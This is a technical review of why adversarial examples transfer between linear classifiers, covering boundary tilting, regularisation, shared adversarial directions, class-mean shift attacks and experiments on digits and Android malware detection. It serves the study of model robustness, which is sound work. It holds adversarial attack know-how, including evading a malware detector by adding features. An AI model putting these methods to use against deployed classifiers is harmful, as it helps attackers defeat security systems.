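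None of the models tilted along directions in which the pixels did not vary, because there is nothing to overfit in those directions. This is consistent with the ridge formula, since λ/(λ + α)² is zero when λ is zero. Models tilt along directions in which the pixels vary a little, but enough to separate a few difficult training examples.

To make this overfitting easy to see, they replaced 5% of the images in their task with half-black and half-white images with pure noise. No classifier can do better than chance on the noise, so the lowest possible error is 2.5%. With regularisation, the support vector machine had a deviation angle of about 3°. Without it, the model classified every training image correctly, including the noise, and its deviation angle was 87°. A fresh sample would contain different noise images and should tilt the boundary in a different direction. If the tilts were unrelated,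 two unregularised models would have an alignment of about 0.002. This figure is calculated from the geometry, because the experiment did not compare models trained on separate samples.

Regularisation prevents tilting only if the penalty applies to suitable coordinates. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, the deviation angle rose to about 86°, even with the best-performing penalty. After whitening, which rescales every principal direction in the same way, it reached 90°, and a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change an image's class. Both classifiers had low test errors on ordinary digits, 1.2% and 1.5%. Rescaling makes low-variance directions look like any others, so the penalty no longer shrinks the weights along them more than the rest. Those weights become very large when converted back to ordinary pixels.

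Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks have a similar problem. Their *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) notes that the weakness of deep networks challenges the common belief that good generalisation and robustness to small perturbations go together. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea by conjecturing that training a network on adversarial examples removes the tilt along low-variance directions.

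### Overfitting or real signal?

The two accounts seem to conflict. Goodfellow and colleagues take transfer as evidence against overfitting, because models should share weaknesses that come from real signal but not those that come from overfitting. Tanay and Griffin, however, attribute the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting.

The Gaussian calculation includes both sources of weakness, and we can measure each. The ideal classifier, whose weight vector is exactly μ, has not overfitted, yet a perturbation of length 3 along μ moves an average input to its boundary. Every model that has learned the task is weak in this direction. The perturbation is small compared with the noise in a typical input, which has a length of about 28. If μ is spread evenly over the 784 components, the perturbation changes each component by about 0.11, compared with a noise standard deviation of 1.

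The private part adds a second weakness. In the model trained on 80 examples, its length is about 3.1, slightly more than that of the shared part. An attacker could ignore μ and move an average input along the private part alone. A step of 2.9 would fool that model but barely affect a model trained on another sample. With 784 examples, the private part has a length of only 1, and the same attack would need a step of 9. The results of Vilucchio and colleagues are consistent with this. Attacks perpendicular to the true weight vector can exploit only errors in the model's weights, and the error rate under these attacks fell faster than under unrestricted ones as the number of examples per dimension grew.

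Boundary tilting can therefore explain why a weakly regularised model is fragile under a white-box attack, while the shared part explains why some of that fragility transfers to other models. Frequent transfer between separately trained models is evidence of a substantial shared part, but it doesn't rule out overfitting, because an attacker can use a larger perturbation to compensate for a moderate private part.

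A tilt along a low-variance direction also does not always come from overfitting. Suppose one component has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has class means of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. If the components are independent and Gaussian, the best weight for each is proportional to its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 500. A classifier with these weights is almost always right, while the nearest centroid classifier is right only 84% of the time. But a perturbation of length 0.05 moves an average input to the boundary of the more accurate classifier, while the nearest centroid classifier requires a length of 1.

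Unregularised models trained on any large samples would learn nearly the same weights, so this weakness would transfer between them. Tanay and Griffin allow for such cases, since they set no limit on how far the most accurate linear classifier can deviate from the nearest centroid classifier. A penalty strong enough to remove the tilt would also remove the most informative component.

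## Is a shared adversarial direction guaranteed, and when does sharing fail?

The alignments calculated so far depend on assumptions about the data, such as Gaussian noise. Charles and colleagues assume much less and prove that accurate linear classifiers share an adversarial direction regardless of how their weights were learned. Their theorems do not establish how far an input must move in that direction, or whether an attacker who knows only one model would find it.

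### One dataset, every separating classifier

Suppose at least one linear classifier gets every example in a training set right. Usually many do, and the maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training examples. Let w* be its weight vector, scaled to length 1. According to the theorem, w* is an adversarial direction for every linear classifier that gets the whole training set right. Moving any positive training example far enough along −w*, or any negative one far enough along +w*, changes the classifier's answer.

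The proof uses two standard facts. The maximum-margin weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs,

w* = α₁y₁x₁ + α₂y₂x₂ + … + α_N y_N x_N,

in which no α is negative. Also, the αs of the positive examples have the same total as those of the negative examples. Now take any classifier, with weights w and bias b, that gets every example right. For each example yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0, so yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > −yᵢb. Multiplying by αᵢ and adding up over the examples gives

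w·w* > −b(α₁y₁ + … + α_N y_N) = 0.

The sum in brackets is zero because the two totals cancel. Since w·w* is positive, each unit of movement along −w* lowers the score by the same amount, so a positive example eventually crosses the boundary. A negative example eventually crosses it when moved along +w*.

Geometrically, because the two totals are equal, w* points from a weighted average of negative examples to a weighted average of positive ones. A linear classifier that is right on every example gives the first average a negative score and the second a positive score, so its score must rise in the direction of w*.

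This argument works for any weighted averages, not just the ones that define w*. The difference between the two class means is also a shared adversarial direction, and so is the difference between any positive example and any negative one. Charles and colleagues use the difference between two such examples in a related proof for linear classifiers and some small neural networks. But moving an image of a 7 far enough towards a 3 turns it into a 3, and any good classifier should then change its answer. The theorem is therefore relevant to adversarial examples only when a short step is enough to change the classifier's answer.

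### How long the shared step must be

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) splits the condition for fooling a linear classifier into two parts. The perturbation must move the score towards the boundary, and far enough to cross it. The theorem guarantees only that the score moves towards the boundary.

Charles and colleagues also give a step length that is always sufficient. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, an input's score is its distance from the boundary. Let γ* be the distance from the maximum-margin boundary to the nearest training example, and γ the same distance for some other separating classifier. Each yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is then at least γ, and the αs add up to 1/γ*, so the proof above gives

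w·w* ≥ γ/γ*.

The left side is the alignment between the two models. A classifier with half the maximum margin therefore has an alignment of at least 0.5 with w*, and the shared step is at most twice as long as the white-box one. For a classifier with 1% of the maximum margin, the guaranteed alignment is only 0.01, and the shared step could be up to 100 times as long.

These factors cancel for the training example nearest to a classifier's boundary. For any separating classifier, a step longer than γ* along the shared direction changes the classifier's answer on that example. Charles and colleagues also state that one step length works for all separating classifiers at every training example. That broader statement is false, and their proof covers only the nearest example.

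A shared direction can require a much longer step than a white-box attack, as an example with three training points shows. The positive points are at (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the negative one is at (−1, 0). The maximum-margin weight vector is (1, 0), with a margin of 1. A classifier with weights (0.01, 1) and no bias also classifies all three correctly, with scores of 0.01, 1.01 and −0.01. Moving a point left by one unit lowers its score under this classifier by 0.01. The point at (1, 0) therefore reaches the boundary after a step of 1, as the theorem predicts, but the one at (1, 1) needs a step of 101. A white-box attack on that point needs a step of only about 1. Shrinking the first weight toward zero makes the shared step for (1, 1) arbitrarily long.

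Charles and colleagues describe limiting the perturbation's size as a natural extension of their work. With such a limit, a shared perturbation may not exist. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) notes that a single perturbation can sometimes fool every classifier in a set, but that one that fools one classifier may not affect the others, and that attacking the average of the classifiers can fail badly.

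### Two independent samples

Separately trained models have different training sets and usually make some errors on them. Charles and colleagues cover this case with a second theorem. It concerns two linear classifiers without a bias, each trained on n examples from the same distribution, and assumes that:

- every input has length at most R, and both weight vectors have length at most B;
- each model gives at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its own training examples a score of 1 or more on the correct side;
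- the two training runs are independent, so that each model's sample is fresh test data for the other.

The learning algorithm can be anything that meets these conditions. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², one direction is then adversarial for both models at no fewer than

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

examples from each sample.

The proof first shows that each model does well on the other's data. A standard generalisation bound limits the error of a model that has short weights and is confidently right on most of its training examples. The first model therefore correctly classifies all but about ρn examples in the second sample, with the two square-root terms added to that number to allow for chance. The second model misclassifies at most another ρn. Both models classify the remaining examples correctly, so the maximum-margin vector of that set is an adversarial direction for both, by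 the argument for a single dataset.

The bound is stronger for larger samples. A score of 1 from a weight vector of length B means that the input is 1/B from the boundary, so BR is the length of the longest input divided by this distance. With BR = 10, ρ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples per sample, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. With 10,000 examples it guarantees a shared direction for 58% of each sample, and with 100,000 for 79%. The figure approaches 90% as the samples grow. If either model is unsure or wrong about half of its training examples, the bound guarantees nothing at any sample size.

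For more than two classes, Charles and colleagues pick two, k and l, and subtract l's weight vector from k's. The difference acts as a two-class classifier, so the same proof applies, with 4BR in place of 2BR because the difference can be twice as long. A long enough step makes l's score exceed k's. The model then gives a wrong answer, though not necessarily l, because the step may have raised a third class's score even more.

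The shared direction in the two-sample theorem comes from the examples that both models classify correctly, so computing it requires both models. An attacker who has only the surrogate would normally step along the surrogate's own weight vector, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this step moves the input towards the target's boundary.

These directions can be far apart, as with the two boundaries described earlier, which are tilted by 81° in opposite ways. An attack computed from either model fails on the other, but the two models share an adversarial direction halfway between their weight vectors. Its cosine with each weight vector is 0.16, so a perturbation along it must be about 6.4 times as long as the white-box one to have the same effect.

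The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) applies the same geometry to a linear classifier and the true rule, also linear, that it is trained to approximate. An adversarial input must change the classifier's answer without changing the true label, so it must not transfer to the true rule. When the angle between the two weight vectors is large, such inputs exist even if the original input is farther from the classifier's boundary than from the true one.

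### A direction that needs no model

The difference between the class means is easy to estimate from data, and an attacker needs no surrogate to use it. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* turns it into an attack, shifting each input by a fixed length ε from the mean of its own class towards the mean of the other. The shift moves a linear classifier's score in the harmful direction exactly when

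Δ = cosine of the angle between w and the difference of class means > 0.

This condition holds exactly when the positive class has a higher average score than the negative class. Every linear classifier with no errors meets it. A classifier with a few errors could fail it if those errors had extreme scores, but on MNIST 3s and 7s, every linear or quadratic model that failed it also had low accuracy.

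For a linear classifier with no errors on two equally common classes, the average step needed to reach the decision boundary, moving parallel to the line between the class means, is exactly half the distance between those means. If δ is half the difference of the means, a unit step along δ changes the score by w·δ/‖δ‖. The scores are on average w·δ away from zero, so the average step is ‖δ‖, which doesn't depend on the classifier. If the classifier makes errors, the paper's bound on the average step adds a term proportional to the error rate times the length of the longest input, divided by Δ.

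So the average step has a universal value even though no single step length works for every example. In the case with three training examples, the average is 1.03 when both classes count equally. Under the classifier with weights (0.01, 1), the example at (1, 1) needs a step of 4.0, and the other two need 0.04 each.

The attack therefore works best when the class means are close together compared with the images themselves. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, the source of this argument, points out that means can be close when each class varies a lot, as in many vision tasks. In its experiment with a linear support vector machine trained on MNIST 4s and 5s, with every image scaled to length 1, images were on average 0.08 from the boundary and 0.72 from the nearest image of the other digit.

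In the test on 3s and 7s, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* used a shift of length 4. The digits remained easy to recognise, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%. The accuracy of a quadratic model, whose score also includes products of pairs of pixels, fell from 99.3% to 51%. The shift was chosen without using either model's weights.

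The linear model had a Δ of 0.55, so the shift of length 4 did as much damage as a white-box perturbation of length 2.2. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, its deviation angle was about 57°. If a second linear model had the same Δ, and the two weight vectors shared only the class-mean direction, the alignment between the models would be 0.30. An attack computed from one model would then have to be 3.3 times as long as a white-box attack to fool the other, while the class-mean shift would have to be 1.8 times as long.

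A quadratic model is a linear classifier of pixel products. The paper proves that the shift in pixels fools the model with non-zero probability if it moves these products mostly from one class mean towards the other. This guarantee is weak compared with the measured drop of 48 percentage points, but it applies to every accurate quadratic model of this task.

Similar shifts worked on other tasks. On all ten digits, shifting every pixel by 0.3, up or down according to the sign of the difference between two class means, cut a linear model's accuracy to 2%. On a set of Android apps described by 1,000 yes-or-no features, changing fewer than 10 features on average cut a linear malware detector's accuracy to 65%. The direction can be useful to an attacker even where the class mean has no clear meaning, as with malware, where the average of many malicious programs is not itself a working program.

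*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that if a smooth function of many Gaussian variables generates the data, the same small perturbation can fool any two accurate classifiers, linear or not, on most inputs. In tests limited to perturbed images that the generating function could produce, the paper's related bound for a single classifier was about ten times the length of the perturbation needed to fool image networks, so the theory is far from tight.

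### Accurate models that use different features

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* shows that attacks on one model do not necessarily fool another, even when both models are accurate and each is easy to fool.

The simplest exception occurs when two models use separate sets of input features. Suppose one linear classifier uses only the top half of each digit and another uses only the bottom half. Their weight vectors over the whole image have a dot product of zero. An attack on the first model changes only pixels that the second ignores, and vice versa, so perturbations don't transfer between them even if both models are accurate and vulnerable to attack. A surrogate trained on whole images would probably have substantial weights in both halves, so its perturbations should still transfer to both models.

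*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports a related contrast in image networks that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks on the input transferred between these networks, but attacks on their internal representations seemingly did not.

Models can also use different features when they receive the same inputs. A task in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* has images of four pixels, in a 2 × 2 square, that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Images with a vertical line are slightly brighter overall, by 0.05 per pixel, and those with a horizontal line are slightly darker by the same amount. Without this difference in brightness, no linear classifier could separate the classes. A quadratic classifier can use the orientation of the line instead, with the score

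(top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right),

which is +1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one.

Both classifiers label every image correctly. The shortest perturbation that brings a vertical-line image to the linear boundary darkens every pixel by 0.05, which is a Euclidean length of 0.1. It leaves the quadratic score at exactly 1, because a uniform change cancels within each bracket. The shortest perturbation for the quadratic classifier moves the values of two diagonally opposite pixels towards each other by 0.5 each, a length of 0.71. This keeps the total brightness the same, so the linear score doesn't change either. The paper uses the task to compare the robustness of the two classifiers, but its formulas also show that neither attack transfers.

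*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* builds a similar case from real digits. On ordinary 3s and 7s, linear and quadratic models were both more than 98% accurate, and gradient attacks of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The paper then changes two pixels near the centre of each image so that they have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. This is called an XOR pattern, after the logical operation that tests whether two values differ.

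The product of the two pixels predicts the label perfectly, and a quadratic model can use it. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear model has to rely on the rest of the image. After training on the altered digits, the linear model was still vulnerable to ordinary gradient attacks, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model. Each attack failed on the other model. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models at once.

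The combined perturbation shows that a shared weakness can exist even when neither model's own attack transfers. But the pattern is artificial, and the paper leaves open whether any real dataset has a similar property. Two linear models could not differ in this way, because neither can use the product of two pixels. Any difference between them has to come from the training procedure or the data.

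### A different loss function

*On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020) compared linear models trained with the 01 loss to linear models trained with the hinge loss. The 01 loss is 1 for a training error and 0 for a right answer, however far the input lies from the boundary. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), so it is larger for errors farther from the boundary.

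Outliers can make hinge loss and 01 loss produce different boundaries. Suppose one boundary misclassifies a single distant example, for which y(w·x + b) is −5, and another misclassifies two nearby examples, at −0.5 each. If all other examples have zero loss, the hinge loss is 6 for the first boundary and 3 for the second, so minimizing it selects the second. The 01 loss is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so minimizing it selects the first.

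Xue and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the first two classes of each of three image datasets. They then attacked the models with sign steps of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.0625 per pixel on the other two. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. Mini ImageNet is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Images | Source of the attack | Hinge model | 01 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No attack | 100 | 99.9 |
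| | Hinge model | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| | 01 model | 97 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| | Hinge model | 0 | 41.3 |
| | 01 model | 76 | 0.8 |
| Mini ImageNet | No attack | 60.7 | 67.5 |
| | Hinge model | 0 | 54.9 |
| | 01 model | 58.6 | 1 |

Hinge attacks transferred to the 01 model very well on MNIST, partly on CIFAR-10 and only a little on Mini ImageNet. Xue and colleagues attribute this pattern to outliers, which should be rare in an easy task such as telling 0s from 1s. They also tested whether attacks transferred well on MNIST because its pixels are mostly black or white. Converting the CIFAR-10 pixels to pure black or white weakened transfer further, leaving the 01 model with 73.9% accuracy under the hinge attack. This counts against the pixel explanation, but Xue and colleagues did not test the outlier explanation directly by removing outliers.

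Attacks from the 01 model barely affected the hinge model on any of the three datasets. Outliers cannot fully explain this, because attacks from the hinge model worked very well against the 01 model on MNIST. Alignment alone cannot explain the imbalance either, because it is the same in both directions.

Xue and colleagues point out that many different weight vectors can have the same, or nearly the same, number of training errors. Their algorithm starts from random weights and adjusts them one at a time, so each run ends at a different solution. Voting helps only when the models make different errors. A majority vote over 32 runs raised the linear 01 classifier's accuracy for all ten digits from 83.7% to 90.8%, while a similar vote left the support vector machine at 91.7%.

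The random starting weights may also explain the imbalance. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weight has no effect on the number of errors, so training may leave it at its random starting value. A sign step against the 01 model would alter these pixels too, which would change that model's score but not the score of a hinge model whose weights there are zero.

Even two 01 models did not share adversarial perturbations. Xue and colleagues trained one 01 model to imitate another, the target, on CIFAR-10. The two gave the same label to most ordinary test images, although their weights were not similar. They agreed much less often on attacked images, and attacks made using the imitator hardly lowered the target's accuracy, even when both models started from the same random seed.

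### Data in which a cue reverses

The two-sample theorem also requires both samples to come from the same distribution. Suppose two hospitals each train a linear classifier to detect a disease from two measurements. The first measurement reflects the disease. The second is the brightness of a scan, which depends on the scanner. One hospital usually sends sick patients to a scanner that produces bright images, and the other usually sends them to one that produces dark images. Brightness predicts the disease at both hospitals, but with opposite signs.

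Let the learned weights be w₁ = (1, 2) and w₂ = (1, −2), with no bias. Their dot product is 1 − 4 = −3 and both have length √5, so their alignment is −3/5 = −0.6.

Both models give a score of 1 to a sick patient with measurements (1, 0). A white-box step of length 0.5 against the first model lowers its score by 1.12, to −0.12, so it gives the wrong answer. The same step raises the second model's score by 0.67, to 1.67, making it more confident in the right answer. This happens because the step mostly darkens the scan, which the second model treats as a sign of disease.

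The theorem does not apply because neither model is accurate on the other hospital's patients. A typical sick patient at the second hospital has measurements of (1, −1), which the first model scores as 1 − 2 = −1. A shared direction still exists for patients whom both models classify correctly. Lowering the first measurement reduces both scores at the same rate, and the patient at (1, 0) reaches both boundaries after a step of length 1, compared with a white-box distance of 0.45 to either boundary.

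How well attacks transfer depends on how heavily the models rely on the reversed cue. If the weights are (1, c) and (1, −c), the alignment is

(1 − c²) / (1 + c²).

It is 0.6 when c = 0.5, zero when c = 1, and −0.6 when c = 2. Attacks therefore transfer as long as the stable measurement has more weight than the reversed one.

Transfer also depends on the data the attacker uses to train the surrogate. With equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, brightness would be uninformative, so the surrogate's weight vector would point along (1, 0). This vector has a cosine of 0.45 with each hospital's weight vector, and perturbations computed from it would fool both models if they were at least 2.2 times as long as those of a white-box attack.

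## How well do attacks transfer when the training sets are separate?

Experiments on handwritten digits show that attacks transfer between linear models trained on separate images. How well they transfer depends mostly on regularisation and the size of the perturbation. An attack computed from a surrogate can do almost as much damage as a white-box attack when regularisation is strong, but it does much less when regularisation is weak, unless the perturbation is large.

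### The main experiment

In their 8-versus-9 test, Demontis and colleagues trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images each. They tested the attacks on 1,000 more images and averaged the results over ten random divisions of the data. The linear models were support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression and ridge classifiers, which fit the labels +1 and −1 by ridge regression. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each, and all six misclassified only 2% or 3% of unaltered test images.

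The attacker could change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε and had to keep every pixel between black and white. Attacks used the full ε instead of stopping at the surrogate's decision boundary. They increased a loss equal to the score multiplied by −y, so the alignments in the paper are cosines between weight vectors.

In the table below, the surrogate and the target are the same kind of model with the same regularisation, but they were trained on separate images. Error rates are the percentage of test images that the target misclassified. At ε = 5, white-box attacks made every model misclassify every image.

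| Model | Alignment | White-box, ε = 1 | Transfer, ε = 1 | White-box, ε = 2 | Transfer, ε = 2 | Transfer, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, strong | 0.88 | 19 | 14 | 79 | 70 | 100 |
| SVM, weak | 0.14 | 96 | 9 | 100 | 27 | 83 |
| Logistic, strong | 0.51 | 60 | 15 | 98 | 64 | 100 |
| Logistic, weak | 0.25 | 89 | 11 | 100 | 40 | 97 |
| Ridge, strong | 0.47 | 83 | 15 | 100 | 81 | 100 |
| Ridge, weak | 0.18 | 100 | 11 | 100 | 46 | 98 |

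Weakly regularised models are easy to fool directly, but attacks computed from them transfer poorly. A step of length 1 computed from one weakly regularised SVM fools a second, trained on separate data, on only about a tenth as many images as a white-box step does.

The alignments also give a rough size for the private part of the weights, p, relative to the shared part, s. If alignment is ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖p‖²), p is about 0.4 times as long as s in the strongly regularised SVM and 2.5 times as long in the weakly regularised one. The two SVMs are still about equally accurate on ordinary digits. The weakly regularised SVM's alignment is only 0.14, but that is about four times the typical cosine between unrelated directions in 784 dimensions.

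### Does alignment predict the error rate?

For linear models, a transferred step of length ε should lower the target's score as much as a white-box step of length ε cos θ, where cos θ is the alignment. This rule can be checked against the published error rates.

- The strongly regularised logistic models have an alignment of 0.51, so a transferred step of 2 should match a white-box step of 1.02. The transferred step caused 64% errors, and a white-box step of 1 caused 60%.
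- For the strongly regularised ridge classifiers, a transferred step of 2 should match a white-box step of 0.94. The error rates were 81% for the transferred step and 83% for a white-box step of 1.
- Against the strongly regularised SVM, a step of 5 from a weakly regularised surrogate (alignment 0.35) and a step of 2 from a strongly regularised one (alignment 0.88) should both match a white-box step of about 1.75. They caused 72% and 70% errors.

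The rule also explains why large perturbations almost always transfer. At ε = 5, even with an alignment of only 0.18, a transferred attack is equivalent to a white-box step of 0.9, which fools a weakly regularised ridge classifier on nearly every image.

However, ε = 5 is large compared with what a white-box attack needs. The shortest successful perturbations that Demontis and colleagues show for two sample digits had lengths of 1.7 and 2.35 against the strongly regularised SVM, and 0.45 and 0.95 against the weakly regularised one. The results at ε = 1 and ε = 2 are therefore better evidence about small perturbations.

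The correlation of 0.91 between alignment and relative success (the transferred error rate divided by the white-box one) comes from tests at ε = 1 on 100 pairings of ten kinds of model, four of them nonlinear. Because the pairings reuse the same ten kinds of model, they provide much less evidence than 100 independent tests would. Relative success is usually well below alignment. For the strongly regularised logistic models, it is 15/60 = 0.25, although their alignment is 0.51. Halving the fall in the score more than halves the number of errors when many images lie between half a step and a full step from the boundary.

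### Which surrogate works best?

Attacks on a weakly regularised SVM transferred better from a strongly regularised surrogate SVM than from another weakly regularised one. At ε = 2, the strongly regularised surrogate raised the target's error to 80%, compared with 27% for the weakly regularised one.

The models' shared and private parts account for this. If the two models' private parts are unrelated and their shared parts point the same way, the alignment between a strongly and a weakly regularised SVM should be the square root of the product of their same-type alignments, √(0.88 × 0.14) = 0.35. The measured values were 0.32 with the strongly regularised model as surrogate and 0.35 with the weakly regularised one. For logistic regression, the prediction is 0.36 and the measured values were 0.35 and 0.37. So in these tests, weakening the penalty mostly increased the private part and hardly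 changed the direction of the shared part.

A different loss function changes the direction of the weight vector somewhat. The same calculation predicts an alignment of 0.64 between the strongly regularised SVM and ridge classifiers, but the measured value was about 0.5. The two methods would probably learn somewhat different directions even with unlimited data.

The strongly regularised SVM was also the hardest linear model to fool. At ε = 2, attacks crafted on surrogates of the other five linear types fooled it on 8% to 41% of images, because its gradients are short and the surrogates' weights were less well aligned with its own.

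Demontis and colleagues propose another way to judge a surrogate, which needs no access to the target. They retrain the surrogate on ten different training sets and measure the variance of its loss at a given input. With their attack loss, this is the variance of the score, so for a linear classifier it measures how much the private part of the weights and the bias change the score from one training set to another. Attacks crafted on surrogates with more variable losses transferred less well. Like gradient length, the variance is only comparable between models trained by the same algorithm.

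For all three linear methods, attacks built on the strongly regularised surrogate transferred better than those built on the weakly regularised one (p < 0.01, two-sided binomial test). With ten repetitions, p falls below 0.01 only if the same surrogate does better in all ten.

### Surrogates trained on less data

In a second set of runs, the surrogate was trained on only 20% of its data, or 1,180 images, while the target was still trained on 5,900. The table shows the transferred error rates (%) at ε = 2, again for surrogates and targets of the same type.

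| Model | 5,900 surrogate images | 1,180 surrogate images |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, strong | 70 | 66 |
| SVM, weak | 27 | 52 |
| Logistic, strong | 64 | 69 |
| Logistic, weak | 40 | 62 |
| Ridge, strong | 81 | 63 |
| Ridge, weak | 46 | 27 |

An attacker evidently does not need much data. The strongly regularised SVM surrogate lost only four percentage points.

Surprisingly, three of the surrogates transferred better when trained on less data, most of all the weakly regularised SVM. A smaller sample should lengthen the private part of the weight vector and weaken transfer, as it did for both ridge classifiers. Demontis and colleagues do not discuss the exception. One possible cause is that logistic regression and SVMs usually weigh the penalty against the sum of the losses, so at a fixed setting, training on a fifth of the examples makes the penalty five times as important relative to the average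 loss. A small sample also contains fewer hard-to-classify digits, so a weakly regularised model can separate the classes without tilting its boundary as far. Ridge regression has a similar penalty but transferred worse with less data, so the penalty alone cannot explain the pattern.

### Android malware

Demontis and colleagues repeated the comparison on DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. They used 30,000 apps to train surrogates and targets, and kept the 5,000 most informative of about a million yes-or-no features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but remove none, since removing code might break the app. The detector was set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate apps, and an attack succeeded if the detector classified the malicious app as legitimate.

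Strongly regularised surrogates again transferred better. The correlation between alignment and relative success was weaker, at 0.69 with five added features, as expected, since the cosine rule is exact only for Euclidean steps. When the attacker can add only a few features, success depends on whether the features with the largest weights in the surrogate also have large weights in the target. Two weight vectors can agree on these few features and differ on the rest, or the reverse.

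### Other tests on digits

Papernot and colleagues tested all ten digits, training five models of each type on five disjoint sets of 10,000 images. Attacks on one logistic regression model (in its softmax form) fooled each of the other four more than 94% of the time. Linear SVMs also shared adversarial examples, but at lower rates. Papernot and colleagues suggest that SVMs resist transfer because training maximises their margins.

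A simpler explanation is that the attacks differed in size. The researchers tuned each attack until it fooled its own surrogate almost every time, using a sign step of 0.3 per pixel for logistic regression and a step setting of 1.5 for SVMs. Later in the same paper, they matched the two attacks by total pixel change, using settings of 0.25 and 5 respectively. By that conversion, the logistic attack in the test on disjoint sets was roughly four times as large as the SVM attack. A sign step of 0.3 can have a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, well above the 5 at which nearly everything transferred between 8-versus-9 classifiers. The comparison therefore does not establish that SVMs share fewer weaknesses than logistic models.

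In the matched experiment, an SVM misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples made to fool a logistic regression model. Both models had learned from the same 50,000 images, so this figure measures transfer between training methods rather than between training sets.

Charles and colleagues trained 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 random images from the MNIST training set. They attacked each SVM on 1,000 test images, using 40 small gradient steps and per-pixel limits from 0.01 to 0.40, then pooled the altered images and measured every SVM's accuracy on them. Attacks computed from SVMs lowered accuracy more than attacks computed from neural networks, and both lowered it much more than random noise of the same size. The comparison with noise is a useful control for the other tests because it shows that the SVMs don't simply fail on any altered digit.

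The 50 training sets partly overlapped. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so two random samples of 10,000 share about a sixth of their images on average. If a classifier's weights are an average over examples, the parts of the weights specific to each of two models would have a correlation of about a sixth. If these parts were as long as the part the models share, the overlap would raise the alignment from 0.50 to 0.58. This increase is too small to explain the whole effect, but it makes the experiment a slightly easier test than one with disjoint sets.

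### Distances between decision boundaries

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* measures how far apart two models' boundaries are. From each test image, the researchers moved in a straight line until the first model changed its answer, then found where a second model changed its answer along the same line. The gap between the two points is the inter-boundary distance. They used three directions:

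- towards the nearest test image with a different label;
- towards an adversarial example for the first model;
- towards a random input that the first model puts in another class.

The models were a logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network. On MNIST, in the direction of the nearest image of another digit, the logistic regression boundary was on average about 4 from the original image, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary. Boundaries were closest to the image in the adversarial direction and farthest from it in random directions. For most pairs of models, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary.

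For two-class linear models, this last finding translates into a condition on the alignment, cos θ, between their weight vectors. Suppose an image is at a distance D from both boundaries. A step along the first model's weight vector reaches the second boundary after D/cos θ, so the gap between the boundaries in that direction is D/cos θ − D. This gap is smaller than D exactly when the alignment is above 0.5. Among same-type pairs of the 8-versus-9 classifiers, the alignment is well above 0.5 for strongly regularised SVMs, barely above it for strongly regularised logistic models, and no higher than 0.5 for the other four types.

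The SVM was an exception here too, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it was the first model. The paper attributes this to training a separate SVM classifier for each of the ten digits against all the others, which changes the problem the attacker has to solve. The attack was the one Papernot and colleagues had designed for SVMs, so the attack itself may contribute to the weak transfer in both papers.

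These distances compare types of model. The paper does not describe giving the models separate training sets, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the effect of training on different data.

### Beyond digits and malware

MNIST digits are small, centred and mostly black or white, and linear models classify 8s and 9s almost perfectly. The linear models that Xue and colleagues trained on photographs from two classes of CIFAR-10 reached only about 82% accuracy, so we cannot use the high alignment between digit classifiers to predict how closely photograph classifiers will align.

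The ten repetitions of the 8-versus-9 test also provide little evidence about new data. MNIST contains about 13,800 images of these two digits and each repetition used 12,800 of them, so every run reshuffled nearly the same images. Agreement between the runs shows that the result does not depend on how the researchers divided the collection, but two collections gathered by different people might produce less similar weights.

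More recently, Hsu and colleagues proved a version of the cosine rule for the exponential loss, e^(−y(w·x)). When the target's weight vector has length 1, a transferred Euclidean step of length ε multiplies its average loss by e^(ε cos θ). At ε = 2, the loss grows by a factor of 5.8 when cos θ is 0.88 and 1.3 when cos θ is 0.14. Their experiments use decision trees and small neural networks, so they do not repeat the tests on linear models.

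Measurements on modern image networks partly resemble the results for regularisation. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that those of networks trained to resist attacks aligned better with each other than with those of ordinary networks, even when the architectures differed. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports the same pattern using its own measure of similarity, which was close to zero between ordinary networks and positive between robust ones. Attacks also transferred better within the robust group.

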